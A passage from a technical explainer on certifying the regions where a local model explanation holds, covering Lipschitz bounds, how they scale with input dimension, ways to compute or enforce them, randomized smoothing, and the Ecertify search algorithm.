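For a credit score that runs from 300 to 850, a half-width of 0.026 means the certificate covers changes of about 14 points either way, provided the other 22 features also stay within their limits. This range is narrow but could include other applicants.

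For images, the certificate may cover nothing useful. A standard image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart. The half-width for the ImageNet photograph is about 0.08 of that spacing, so the cube contains no other image that such a file could store. With these constants, the same is true for any input with more than about 1,000 features. If the explanation puts all its weight on one colour value, the best cube from l has almost twice the half-width, but that is still under a fifth of the spacing.

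A user can certify a wider region if only k of the d features will change. The same derivation then applies with k in place of d and only the weights of those k features in ‖α‖₁. For two of the 23 credit features, the half-width is at least 0.088.

All these figures assume l = 1, which is an arbitrary choice. The average of d features has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/√d, yet it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If l and ‖α‖ were both 1/√d, the half-width would be 0.125 for every input in the table. If both were √d, the half-width for the ImageNet photograph would be less than a millionth. The Euclidean certificate keeps its size only if l falls at least as fast as 1/√d, so whether it shrinks in practice depends on how steep real models become as features are added.

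### How steep networks become with more inputs

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) studied this because steep networks are easy to fool with small changes to an image. It starts with one neuron connected to d inputs. Before training, the neuron's weights are usually drawn at random with a variance of 1/d, so that the size of the output does not depend on the number of inputs. Each weight then has a typical size of 1/√d. The weight vector has a Euclidean length of about 1 for any d, but the absolute values of the weights add up to about 0.8√d, which is 8 for 100 inputs and 80 for 10,000.

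So l stays constant while l_∞ grows with √d. For such a neuron, l_∞ is about 0.8 times l√d, close to the maximum that the Euclidean certificate allows for. Switching to l_∞ therefore gains little, and the certified cube shrinks roughly as 1/√d with either constant.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of their architecture. They assume that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, and that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. The result for absolute slopes also requires the network's connections to treat all inputs alike. Under these conditions, the Euclidean length of each class score's gradient does not depend on d, while the sum of its absolute slopes is proportional to √d. The theorems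 do not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. On held-out images, the sum of the absolute slopes of the training loss still grew in proportion to √d. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to increase the network's error, slowed and eventually stopped this growth. Accuracy barely changed at first but began to fall when the growth had almost disappeared.

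These measurements are averages over images, but they are still relevant to the certificate because a Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than the slope at any input. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the class-score gradients, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 2, so if the loss gradient grows, the gradient of at least one class score must grow too.

For the enlarged images, the growth is avoidable in principle, because a network could average each group of copied pixels and then apply the classifier for the original size. Moving every pixel by at most w moves each average by at most w, so this network has the same l_∞ constant at every resolution, and its Euclidean constant falls as 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say adversarial training acts much as if the network first reduced the images to their original size. When they used photographs with real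 detail at 256 pixels per side, vulnerability depended on resolution in essentially the same way. However, adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on reduced ones.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, estimate the steepest slope anywhere, but only for untrained networks. For very wide networks without biases, they prove that l is of order √d and l_∞ of order d, with high probability. Both grow faster by a factor of √d than Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, because the two papers scale the random weights differently. Rescaling the first and last layers to match the earlier convention divides both constants by about √d, which leaves l independent of d and l_∞ proportional to √d. Steepness grows very slowly with depth, and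 a network with 100 hidden layers is only about 2.4 times as steep as one with a single hidden layer.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also found that classifiers trained on higher-resolution ImageNet images were more vulnerable, although the images' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, did not change. Padding small images with grey pixels had a similar effect. The grey pixels carry no information, like the unused features in the single-feature model, but a trained network may still respond to them.

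Training method also affects robustness at high resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared defences on three image datasets at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels. Adversarial training produced the most robust model in all but one combination of dataset and resolution. No finite set of queries, including these tests, can establish the Lipschitz constant that a certificate needs.

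### How input scaling changes the constants

A Lipschitz constant depends on the units of the features. Dividing every feature by √d multiplies l by √d and divides the certified half-width by √d, but the cube still covers the same inputs. A large constant may therefore only reflect the choice of units. But rescaling the features by different amounts changes the region, because a cube in the new units is a box with unequal sides in the old ones.

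Papers on this subject use two conventions for scaling inputs. Some keep each feature in a fixed range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean length of an image grows in proportion to √d. Theoretical work often scales every input to a length of about 1 instead, which makes each feature smaller as d grows. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) consider the fixed range more natural for images. They measure sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the gradient, which is the same under either convention.

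With features in a fixed range, that sensitivity is roughly √d times the local steepness. The denominator of the best-cube formula contains the same product, l√d, but l is the steepest slope anywhere rather than the local one. The Euclidean certificate therefore needs a sensitivity that does not grow with d to keep its size, as long as the bound holds at every input.

### Smoothness and the number of parameters

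Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that some models must be steep because they have too few parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at least of order

√(nd/p)

for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Ordinary interpolation needs about n parameters, but smooth interpolation, with a constant that does not grow, needs about nd.

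The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its mean on almost all inputs, and more tightly so as d grows. Suppose the labels are random, each +1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L can come close to both values, but for at least one of them, the probability of coming close on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like exp(p) functions, so if p is much smaller than nd/L², probably none of them fits.

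Converting this bound to features that run from 0 to 1 divides the constant by √d, so l must be at least of order √(n/p). By the best-cube formula, the half-width is then at most about θ̄√(p/(nd)). If the data and the number of parameters stay fixed, the Euclidean certificate must shrink as 1/√d. For the certificate to stay the same size, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to d.

The theorem does not force the same decline when the certifier knows l_∞. We know only that l_∞ is at least l, which limits the half-width to about θ̄√(p/n), a bound that does not depend on d. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of their law holds for largest-coordinate distance, but Dirksen and colleagues list the extension to other distances as an open question.

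It is also unclear which d to use for photographs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution rises, so images do not spread out evenly over all the dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that their law applies with a smaller effective dimension, and prove this for data on certain curved surfaces. If the effective dimension is k, the limit on the half-width becomes θ̄√(p/(nk)). Higher resolution adds pixels but may leave k almost unchanged, in which case the law does not imply that the cube shrinks.

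Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments in a discussion they call "highly speculative". For the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so the law predicts that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they predict that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

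Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. The original theorem limits the size of the parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks still obey it, up to a logarithmic factor, when the inputs are Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends such laws to data without isoperimetry but keeps the limit on the parameters. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on a standard inequality for bounded quantities only when the Lipschitz constant is below about √d. For a table with 23 features, √d is less than 5, so isoperimetry helps only for a narrow range of Lipschitz constants.

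Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth model. Bombari and colleagues study random-features models, which are two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the output weights. They prove that when d is large enough relative to n, the sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, however many neurons the model has. The sensitivity does reach the order of √(nd/p) in a different simplified network, which is linearised around its initial weights and has a symmetric activation function. For that model, about nd parameters are both necessary and sufficient for smoothness.

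The law also applies only to models that partly memorise their training labels. When two applicants have identical records but only one repays, the lender's model must give both the same score. A model that returns the correct probability of repayment has an average squared error at about the noise level, so the law sets no minimum on its Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches that level to get a smooth model without the extra parameters.

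## Where a trustworthy Lipschitz bound comes from

Every certificate so far has relied on a supplied Lipschitz constant l. Queries alone cannot prove that l is valid for an arbitrary model, so a valid l has to come from someone who can see the weights, from a network designed to satisfy a chosen l, or from a modification that gives any model a known constant.

### What queries reveal about l

The lender's model returned 0.68 for the applicant at (0.6, 0.4) and 0.73 for the one at (0.7, 0.4). The output changed by 0.05 over a distance of 0.1, which is a slope of 0.5, so l is at least 0.5. Other pairs of queries may raise this figure but can't lower it. The largest slope among all queried pairs is therefore a lower bound on l, but a certificate needs an upper bound. The queried slopes would miss the steep dip hidden between grid points in the earlier example.

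Shehu (2026), in *Adaptivity, Anchoring, and the Exact Oracle Complexity of Stochastic Fixed-Point Iterations*, proves a similar limit for a different problem. A contraction is a function from a space to itself that multiplies every distance by at most some factor γ below 1. It has exactly one fixed point, a point that it maps to itself, and applying the function repeatedly leads there. The distance from the current point to the fixed point is at most the length of the next step divided by 1 − γ. If that step is 0.01, the fixed point is within 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but may be as far as 1 away when γ is 0.99. Shehu proves that no algorithm can soundly certify this distance from finitely many queries unless it has an upper bound on γ. Ratios computed from queries can't provide one, because they only bound γ from below.

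Knowing the model's form can change this. If the certifier knows that the lender's model is linear, three well-chosen queries determine its two weights and its intercept, and the weights give l exactly. But the certifier must learn that the model is linear from a source other than the queries.

### A false certificate from a wrong constant

A certifier might instead accept a declared l and check it against the available data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in robot control in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. A simulator predicts where a robot will go if it carries out a fixed sequence of commands, and a few observations show how far the simulator's predictions differ from the real system's behaviour. The user declares a Lipschitz bound on this prediction error. The method uses the bound and the observations to compute a tube that should contain the robot's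 real path, and it certifies the plan if the tube avoids every obstacle.

Before computing the tube, the method compares every pair of observations. It rejects the declared bound if the observed errors at any two points differ by more than the bound permits over the distance between those points, after allowing for measurement noise. A bound that passes this check may still be wrong anywhere between the observations.

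Huang and colleagues then declared a bound 31.7 times smaller than the constant they measured over the tested region, but the consistency test found no pair of observations that contradicted it. The resulting tube was too narrow, and the method certified a plan whose real path reached an obstacle. When they added measurement noise, the same bound passed the test again, but the noise also widened the tube, so the method did not certify the plan. When they halved the declared bound, the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

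An error of that size would have a similar effect on an explanation's certificate. Suppose the lender declares l = 1.5 when the true constant is 31.7 times larger, about 48. The formula then certifies a radius of 0.041, although the true constant supports only 0.002, so the certificate can be false. Overstating l would instead shrink the certified region.

According to Huang and colleagues, a valid Lipschitz bound can come from equations of motion whose parameters lie in known ranges, or from a separately certified model of the error. For a machine-learning model, the equations are its architecture and weights.

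### Computing a bound from the weights

For the simplest models, the owner can write l down directly. A linear model's Euclidean constant is the length of its weight vector. Logistic regression passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so the constant of its predicted probability is at most a quarter of the length of its coefficient vector. With coefficients (4, 3), the length is 5, so the constant is at most 1.25.

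A feed-forward neural network alternates linear layers with activations. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU activation never increases the distance between two inputs. Since each linear layer multiplies that distance by at most its spectral norm, the product of the norms is a valid l for the whole network.

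The product can be much too large even for a tiny network. Take

g(y) = 0.5 max(0, 2y₁) + 2 max(0, 0.5y₂).

The first layer multiplies y₁ by 2 and y₂ by 0.5, so its norm is 2. The second layer has weights 0.5 and 2, so its norm is 2.06, and the product is 4.12. But for positive inputs g(y) is y₁ + y₂, whose constant is 1.41, and g is no steeper anywhere else. The product is 2.9 times too large because multiplying the norms assumes that both layers stretch the same direction most, while the first layer stretches y₁ more and the second stretches y₂ more. For an explanation with weights (1, 1) and a tolerance of 0.1, using the product cuts the certified radius from 0.035 to 0.018. These errors multiply in a deep network, so if ten layers each contributed an unnecessary factor of 2, the product would be 1,024 times too large.

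*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard, citing Virmaux and Scaman (2018) among others. Researchers therefore look for upper bounds that are tighter than the product of the layers' constants and practical to compute.

LipSDP, one of the best-known methods, uses the fact that an activation such as ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. A network with one input shows how this helps:

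g(y) = max(0, y − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − y).

This is the distance from y to 0.5, so its true constant is 1, but the product of the layer norms is 2. Consider two inputs that differ by Δ. Let a be the resulting change in the first ReLU's output and b the change in the second's, so that g changes by a + b. A ReLU passes on at least none and at most all of the change in its input, so a(Δ − a) and b(−Δ − b) cannot be negative. Now

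Δ² − (a + b)² = 2a(Δ − a) + 2b(−Δ − b) + (Δ − a + b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so g changes by at most |Δ|, which proves that l = 1 is valid.

LipSDP automates this kind of proof. It assigns a multiplier to each activation (both are 2 here) and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest l for which the remainder is never negative. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and it takes a lot of computation for large networks.

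*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, a 2026 paper on control systems, reviews several faster methods. One of them, ECLipsE, replaces the single large problem with a series of small ones. According to the paper, ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments. ECLipsE is still sound when it misses the best multipliers, because any multipliers that complete the proof give a valid bound. Another method, EP-LipSDP, rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues and keeps LipSDP's optimal bound.

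### Bounds that hold only near the input

A certificate around x only needs a bound on how steep the model is near x. A local Lipschitz bound covers a chosen region, where many ReLUs may stay on or off throughout, and it can be much smaller than the global constant. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives three ways to compute such bounds. The most accurate solves small semidefinite programs, a faster one uses fewer variables, and the third replaces the programs with explicit formulas, which can make the bound looser.

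If the Lipschitz bound l_R holds within distance R of x and the explanation is exact at x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and θ̄/(‖α‖ + l_R). The cap at R is necessary because the model may be steeper beyond that distance.

The model from the earlier example depends only on the share of their credit limit an applicant has used. Its output stays at 0.5 for shares above 0.4 and falls at a rate of 1.5 between 0.2 and 0.4. For an applicant at 0.6, let the explanation be the constant 0.5 and the tolerance 0.1. The global constant gives a certified radius of 0.067. Within 0.2 of the applicant the model is flat, so the local constant is zero and the certificate covers the full 0.2. Choosing R = 0.25 includes part of the slope, which raises the local constant to 1.5 and brings the certified radius back to 0.067. The owner can try several values of R and keep the largest certified radius,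 but must repeat the work for each applicant.

Better computation can lower a Lipschitz bound only as far as the true constant. Brau and colleagues plot the class scores of a ResNet-56, a standard image network, near one CIFAR-10 photograph. The top class's lead over the runner-up falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. Any valid Lipschitz bound for that lead must be at least this large, so a usefully small one would require a different network.

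### Networks built to a chosen bound

A designer can fix the constant before training by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases distances, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. Designers prefer layers with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. With these layers, the product bound stays close to the network's true constant because no direction is stretched more than another.

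Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- A penalty in the training objective pushes each matrix towards orthogonality. In practice this gets close without guaranteeing it, so the constant may exceed 1.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ.
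- The optimiser itself moves only between orthogonal matrices.

ReLU activations erase differences between negative inputs, so a stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value function while preserving the size of the gradient. Designers often replace ReLUs with activations that sort pairs or groups of values, which reorders the values without shrinking them. Another solution is to add residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and let 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs.

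*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third approach. Its network replaces convolutions with shifts that move parts of the image's internal representation by one position, which cannot change the representation's length. The table gives its best results for small radii. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably stays the same under any change within the stated Euclidean distance.

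| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

The two CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1, about seven times the previous radius. Its ordinary accuracy was 41.0%. Its certified accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier method. Larger networks did better, so limited size accounts for some of the accuracy lost to the constraint, but even the two-billion-parameter network misclassified 43% of the photographs.

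These radii are Euclidean. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, the largest cube that fits inside even a ball of radius 1 has a half-width of only 0.0026, about two-thirds of the spacing between stored colour levels.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 also means little without the scale of the output. Newhouse and colleagues repeat an observation by Béthune and others that dividing any L-Lipschitz classifier's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz. This changes none of its decisions, but a tolerance of 0.25 on the new scores equals one of 0.25L on the old scores.

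In the lender's model, no two applicants are more than 1.41 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz score can vary by at most 1.41 across all applicants. If the model applies the logistic curve directly to that score, with the probabilities centred on 0.5, they range only from 0.33 to 0.67. To cover the range from 0.05 to 0.95, the lender must first multiply the score by at least 4.2. This raises the probability's Lipschitz constant from 0.25 to about 1.04, which is the constant to use when the explanation describes the probability.

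### When software understates the constant

The theorems behind these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but a certifier computes in finite precision and sometimes uses approximate norms. Brau and colleagues warn about the power method, a common way of estimating a matrix's norm. It repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches, so its estimate approaches the true norm from below. If the software stops early, the estimate is too small, which makes the certified region too large.

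For example, a matrix that stretches one axis by 2 and the other by 1.9 has norm 2. Starting from a vector midway between the axes, the first step measures a stretch of 1.95, an error of 2.5%. If 20 layers had the same relative error, the product of their estimated norms would be 39% too small. Gram iteration instead approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early gives a loose but valid bound.

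Such errors have already affected robustness certification. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code for the GloRo method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Tobler and others also wrote a certifier and proved its code correct.

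Even a network designed to be 1-Lipschitz can slightly exceed that bound because of numerical errors. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit precision and approximates the matrix exponential, then restores orthogonality after each pass through the training data. An owner can account for small errors by recomputing the norms of the final weights with a method that approaches the true value from above. If the result is 1.02, the certificate should use 1.02 rather than 1.

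### Transformers

Most language models are transformers. Their central component, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of transformed copies of all the vectors, and the weights depend on products between vectors.

The problem appears in a sequence of three tokens, each represented by a single number: A, 0 and −A. All the learned weights are set to 1. The output for the middle token is initially 0, because the other two cancel. Moving the middle token slightly towards A gives A more weight and −A less. The output then changes at a rate of (2A² + 1)/3, which has no limit unless A does. The rate is 1 for A = 1, 67 for A = 10 and 6,667 for A = 100.

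Standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, though the constant may be large. Layer normalisation bounds these inputs by rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. But it can itself have a very large Lipschitz constant, because it divides by the spread of the vector's entries, which can be close to zero.

Newhouse and colleagues enforced a Lipschitz bound on transformers by removing layer normalisation, scaling attention differently and limiting the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. A small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 correctly predicted the next character or token in Shakespeare's text about 60% of the time. It reached a lower loss than a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

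On general internet text, constraining the model reduced accuracy much more. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Relaxing the weight limits raised accuracy to 36.5% but increased the bound to 10¹¹⁰. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With a tolerance of 0.25, that bound certifies a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

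The model is probably much less steep than this bound allows. Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound by combining worst cases layer by layer, and they say it may be loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. These measurements suggest that a tighter bound may exist, but they are not a bound themselves, because they cover only the tokens in that batch.

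In 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

### Adding noise to any model

Randomized smoothing turns a model with undisclosed weights into one with a known Lipschitz constant. For a model g with outputs between 0 and 1, the smoothed output at x is the average of g over copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every feature. Brau and colleagues give the key result that applying the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function to the smoothed output yields a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The cumulative distribution function has a maximum slope of about 0.4, so the smoothed output itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ.

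This result does not require g to be continuous, so it covers boosted trees as well as neural networks. With σ = 0.25, for instance, the constant is 1.6, close to the value assumed for the lender.

The certifier still has to estimate the smoothed output at x by querying the model on noisy copies of x. With 1,000 queries, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average within about 0.052 of the true value with 99% probability. This uncertainty reduces the tolerance just as an error at the explanation's centre does. It takes up more than half of a tolerance of 0.1, and even 10,000 queries leave an uncertainty of about 0.016. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated probability, even though its Lipschitz constant is certain.

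The smoothed model can also differ widely from the original. Suppose g returns 1 for credit scores of at least 0.5 and 0 for lower ones. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed model returns 0.31 at a score of 0.45, where the original returns 0. An explanation that matches the smoothed model at that point has an infidelity of 0.31 to the original. The certificate is therefore useful only if the lender adopts the smoothed model for its decisions.

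Gaussian smoothing also becomes less suitable for certifying cubes as the number of features grows. In a two-class problem, if the model assigns a fraction p of the noisy copies to the winning class, the decision is certified within a Euclidean distance of σ times the normal quantile of p. At p = 0.999 that quantile is 3.09. If every colour value in an ImageNet photograph may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the corners of the resulting cube are 12.2 from its centre, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Certifying the whole cube then requires a σ of at least 3.9. The noise would have a standard deviation almost four times the range of a colour value, and only very coarse properties of the photograph, such as its average brightness, would remain detectable.

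When the Gaussian noise has the same size in every feature, no formula that uses only the vote and σ can avoid this. Consider a classifier that adds up all the colour values and compares the sum with a threshold. Smoothing does not move its decision boundary. For any given vote, some threshold makes the decision change at a corner of the largest cube inside the certified ball. No larger cube is safe for this classifier, so a sound certificate based only on the vote and σ cannot cover one.

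### Models with no finite constant

Dhurandhar and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees for both Arrhythmia and HELOC, so neither of their tabular models has a finite Lipschitz constant. Their image models, a ResNet50 and a VGG11, do have finite constants, but the owner would need to bound them from the weights.

Restricting the inputs to values that can occur makes a tree's Lipschitz constant finite, but this rarely helps. A credit score in whole points from 300 to 850 has a spacing of 1/550 after rescaling. A drop of 0.18 between neighbouring scores therefore gives a slope of 99, and with a tolerance of 0.1, the certified radius is smaller than one point.

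An owner with access to the trees can avoid Lipschitz constants. A tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives a constant output on each one. A linear explanation takes its highest and lowest values on a box at the corners, so comparing those values with the tree's output gives the exact worst infidelity on that box. This is easy for a single tree, but combining many trees can divide the inputs into an enormous number of boxes.

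A Lipschitz certificate can't be used with a service that returns only a final decision, such as "approve" or "decline". Rounded scores are less of a problem. If the service rounds a Lipschitz score to two decimal places, each output is off by at most 0.005. This error can occur at both x and the other input, so the certifier can allow for rounding by reducing the tolerance by 0.01.

### Checking an owner's claim

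A lender may be willing to state its model's Lipschitz bound l but not to publish the model. The certifier can look for pairs of queries that contradict the claim, focusing on places where the output changes quickly. The robot experiment showed that a claim can pass this test and still be badly wrong.

To confirm the claim, someone has to check it against the weights. An independent auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish only l. LipSDP suits this arrangement because verifying a proof is easier than finding one. The owner can search for good multipliers and give them to the auditor, who only needs to check that the resulting matrix satisfies the required condition. Multipliers that don't prove the bound fail this check, so a mistake in the owner's search won't lead the auditor to accept a false bound.

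In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the auditor. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The owner would publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then prove that the committed weights satisfy the claimed bound. The product of layer norms is a natural bound to prove because it takes little computation, but it is loose, so the certified region would still be smaller than a tighter bound would allow.

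Whether the bound comes from an auditor or a proof, the certifier must also know that it applies to the model answering the queries. If the lender retrains its model or replaces it with a compressed copy, the old l may no longer be valid, and the certifier must recheck every certificate that used it.

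## Using the query-free region as the starting point of a search

The query-free region is often much smaller than the region where the explanation holds, so it is more useful as a starting point than as a final answer. Ecertify, the search algorithm of Dhurandhar and colleagues, can start from it. An inner test checks the shell between two nested cubes around x. It returns yes if it finds no violation, and otherwise returns no along with an input that breaks the tolerance. An outer loop chooses which cubes to test, and it works the same way however the test samples the shell.

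### The outer loop

The loop tracks three half-widths. The lower half-width belongs to the largest cube accepted so far, and the upper half-width belongs to the next cube to test. The third, which starts at infinity, limits how large a cube is still worth testing. Before the first round, the algorithm checks the explanation at x itself and returns −1 if it does not meet the tolerance there. Each round then tests the shell between the lower and upper cubes.

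- After a yes, the upper half-width becomes the new lower one. The next cube is twice as wide, unless the midpoint between the accepted half-width and the cap is smaller, in which case the loop uses the midpoint.
- After a no, the violating input sets a new cap, and the next half-width is midway between the lower half-width and the cap.

The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, which Dhurandhar and colleagues set at 10, and returns the largest half-width it accepted. Their implementation also stops once the lower and upper half-widths differ by no more than 0.1/d, because sampling from a very thin shell is hard. In a cube of half-width 1, a shell of that thickness holds about a tenth of the volume, whatever the number of features.

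This stopping rule limits how precisely the search can measure small cubes. For an ImageNet photograph, which they count as 224 × 224 inputs, the gap is about two millionths, and several of the half-widths they plot for SHAP on ImageNet are only a few millionths.

### How one violation sets the cap

The loop computes the distance between x and the violating input in each feature, then sets the cap to the smallest distance that is larger than the lower half-width.

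Suppose the search for the lender's applicant at (0.6, 0.4) starts with a lower half-width of 0, and the test finds a violation at (0.9, 0.41). The violating point differs from the applicant by 0.3 in credit score and 0.01 in the age of the accounts, so the cap becomes 0.01. The search will never again test a half-width above 0.01, even though the true half-width is 0.2 with the slopes given earlier for this model.

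The violation shows only that the half-width can't exceed the largest distance, here 0.3. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared the smallest, largest and mean distances as caps on their artificial sum-of-features model, with up to about 2,000 features. The choice made little difference with tens of features. With more features, the largest and mean distances led to half-widths above the true one, while the smallest gave results slightly below it and ran fastest. The overestimates occur because sampling misses some violations, so the test accepts cubes that are too wide. Using the smallest distance partly compensates for this.

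The sum-of-features model may also make this rule look better than it is. If the test finds a violation at a random input in a cube of half-width 1, the smallest of the input's d coordinate distances from x averages 1/(d + 1). The true half-width is 1/d, so a single violation can put the cap close to it even if later tests find nothing. Dhurandhar and colleagues do not state their starting half-widths, so it is unclear how much this contributed to their results.

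The model that returns only its first feature would be a harder case. Its true half-width is 1 for any d. With 23 features and a starting cube of half-width 2, about half of all random inputs violate the tolerance. For such an input, the smallest distance from the cube's center along any single feature averages about 0.08. The search would then return a cube less than a tenth as wide as the true one.

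Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest that the test return the violating input nearest to x, instead of the one with the worst fidelity, to shrink the search faster. With the smallest-distance rule, this change could also make the cap too low more often.

### Putting the Lipschitz cube into the loop

The lower half-width normally starts at 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues propose starting it at the half-width of a cube inside the certified ball if the model has a known Lipschitz constant and the explanation is linear. The first test then covers only the shell outside that cube. Dhurandhar and colleagues do not say how to choose the first upper half-width, but twice the lower one is a natural choice because the loop already doubles after each success.

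A higher starting point also protects against setting the cap too low, because the loop ignores distances within the lower half-width. If the search starts from the lender's certified cube, which has a half-width of 0.029, the violation at (0.9, 0.41) sets the cap at 0.3 instead of 0.01, and the next cube to test has a half-width of 0.16.

The published algorithm needs two small changes to work with this start. First, its result should start at the Lipschitz half-width instead of 0. The algorithm updates the result only after a successful test, so if every test failed, it would return 0 and discard a cube that the inequality had already certified. Second, the stopping rule needs to change. For the lender, the first two half-widths are 0.029 and 0.058, and the gap between them is less than 0.1/d, which is 0.05. If the program checks the gap before testing, it stops without running any tests.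 A stopping rule based on the ratio of the two half-widths would avoid this.

The returned cube now has a proven core and a surrounding shell that the search has only sampled. The algorithm reports only the half-width of the whole cube, so the user can't tell where the core ends. If it also reported the starting half-width, the user would know which inputs have a sound guarantee.

That guarantee still depends on l, and the search will not detect a false l because it never queries the core. Suppose the model is the sum of 10 features, the explanation is constant, and the tolerance is 0.25. The largest valid cube has a half-width of 0.025, but if the owner states an l that is ten times too small, the certified cube has a half-width of 0.25. A perfect test would reject cubes of half-width 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching 0.25 without querying inside the certified cube. An unbroken run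 of rejections like this is a reason to recheck l, since a valid bound would produce it only if the certified cube were already almost as large as possible.

### The same search from two starting points

The sum of 10 features illustrates how starting from the certified region changes the search. The explanation's weights are again 0.75 times the model's and the tolerance is 0.25, so the true half-width is 0.1 and the certified one is 1/70, or about 0.014. Assume the test is perfect and returns the worst input in the cube whenever the cube fails. For this model, the worst input is a corner, where every feature has moved by the same amount, so the cap equals the half-width just tested.

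The table shows the loop starting first with a lower half-width of 0 and an upper half-width of 1, and then with 1/70 and 2/70. Each entry gives the half-width tested and the answer.

| Round | Start at 0 and 1 | Start at 1/70 and 2/70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: no | 0.029: yes |
| 2 | 0.5: no | 0.057: yes |
| 3 | 0.25: no | 0.114: no |
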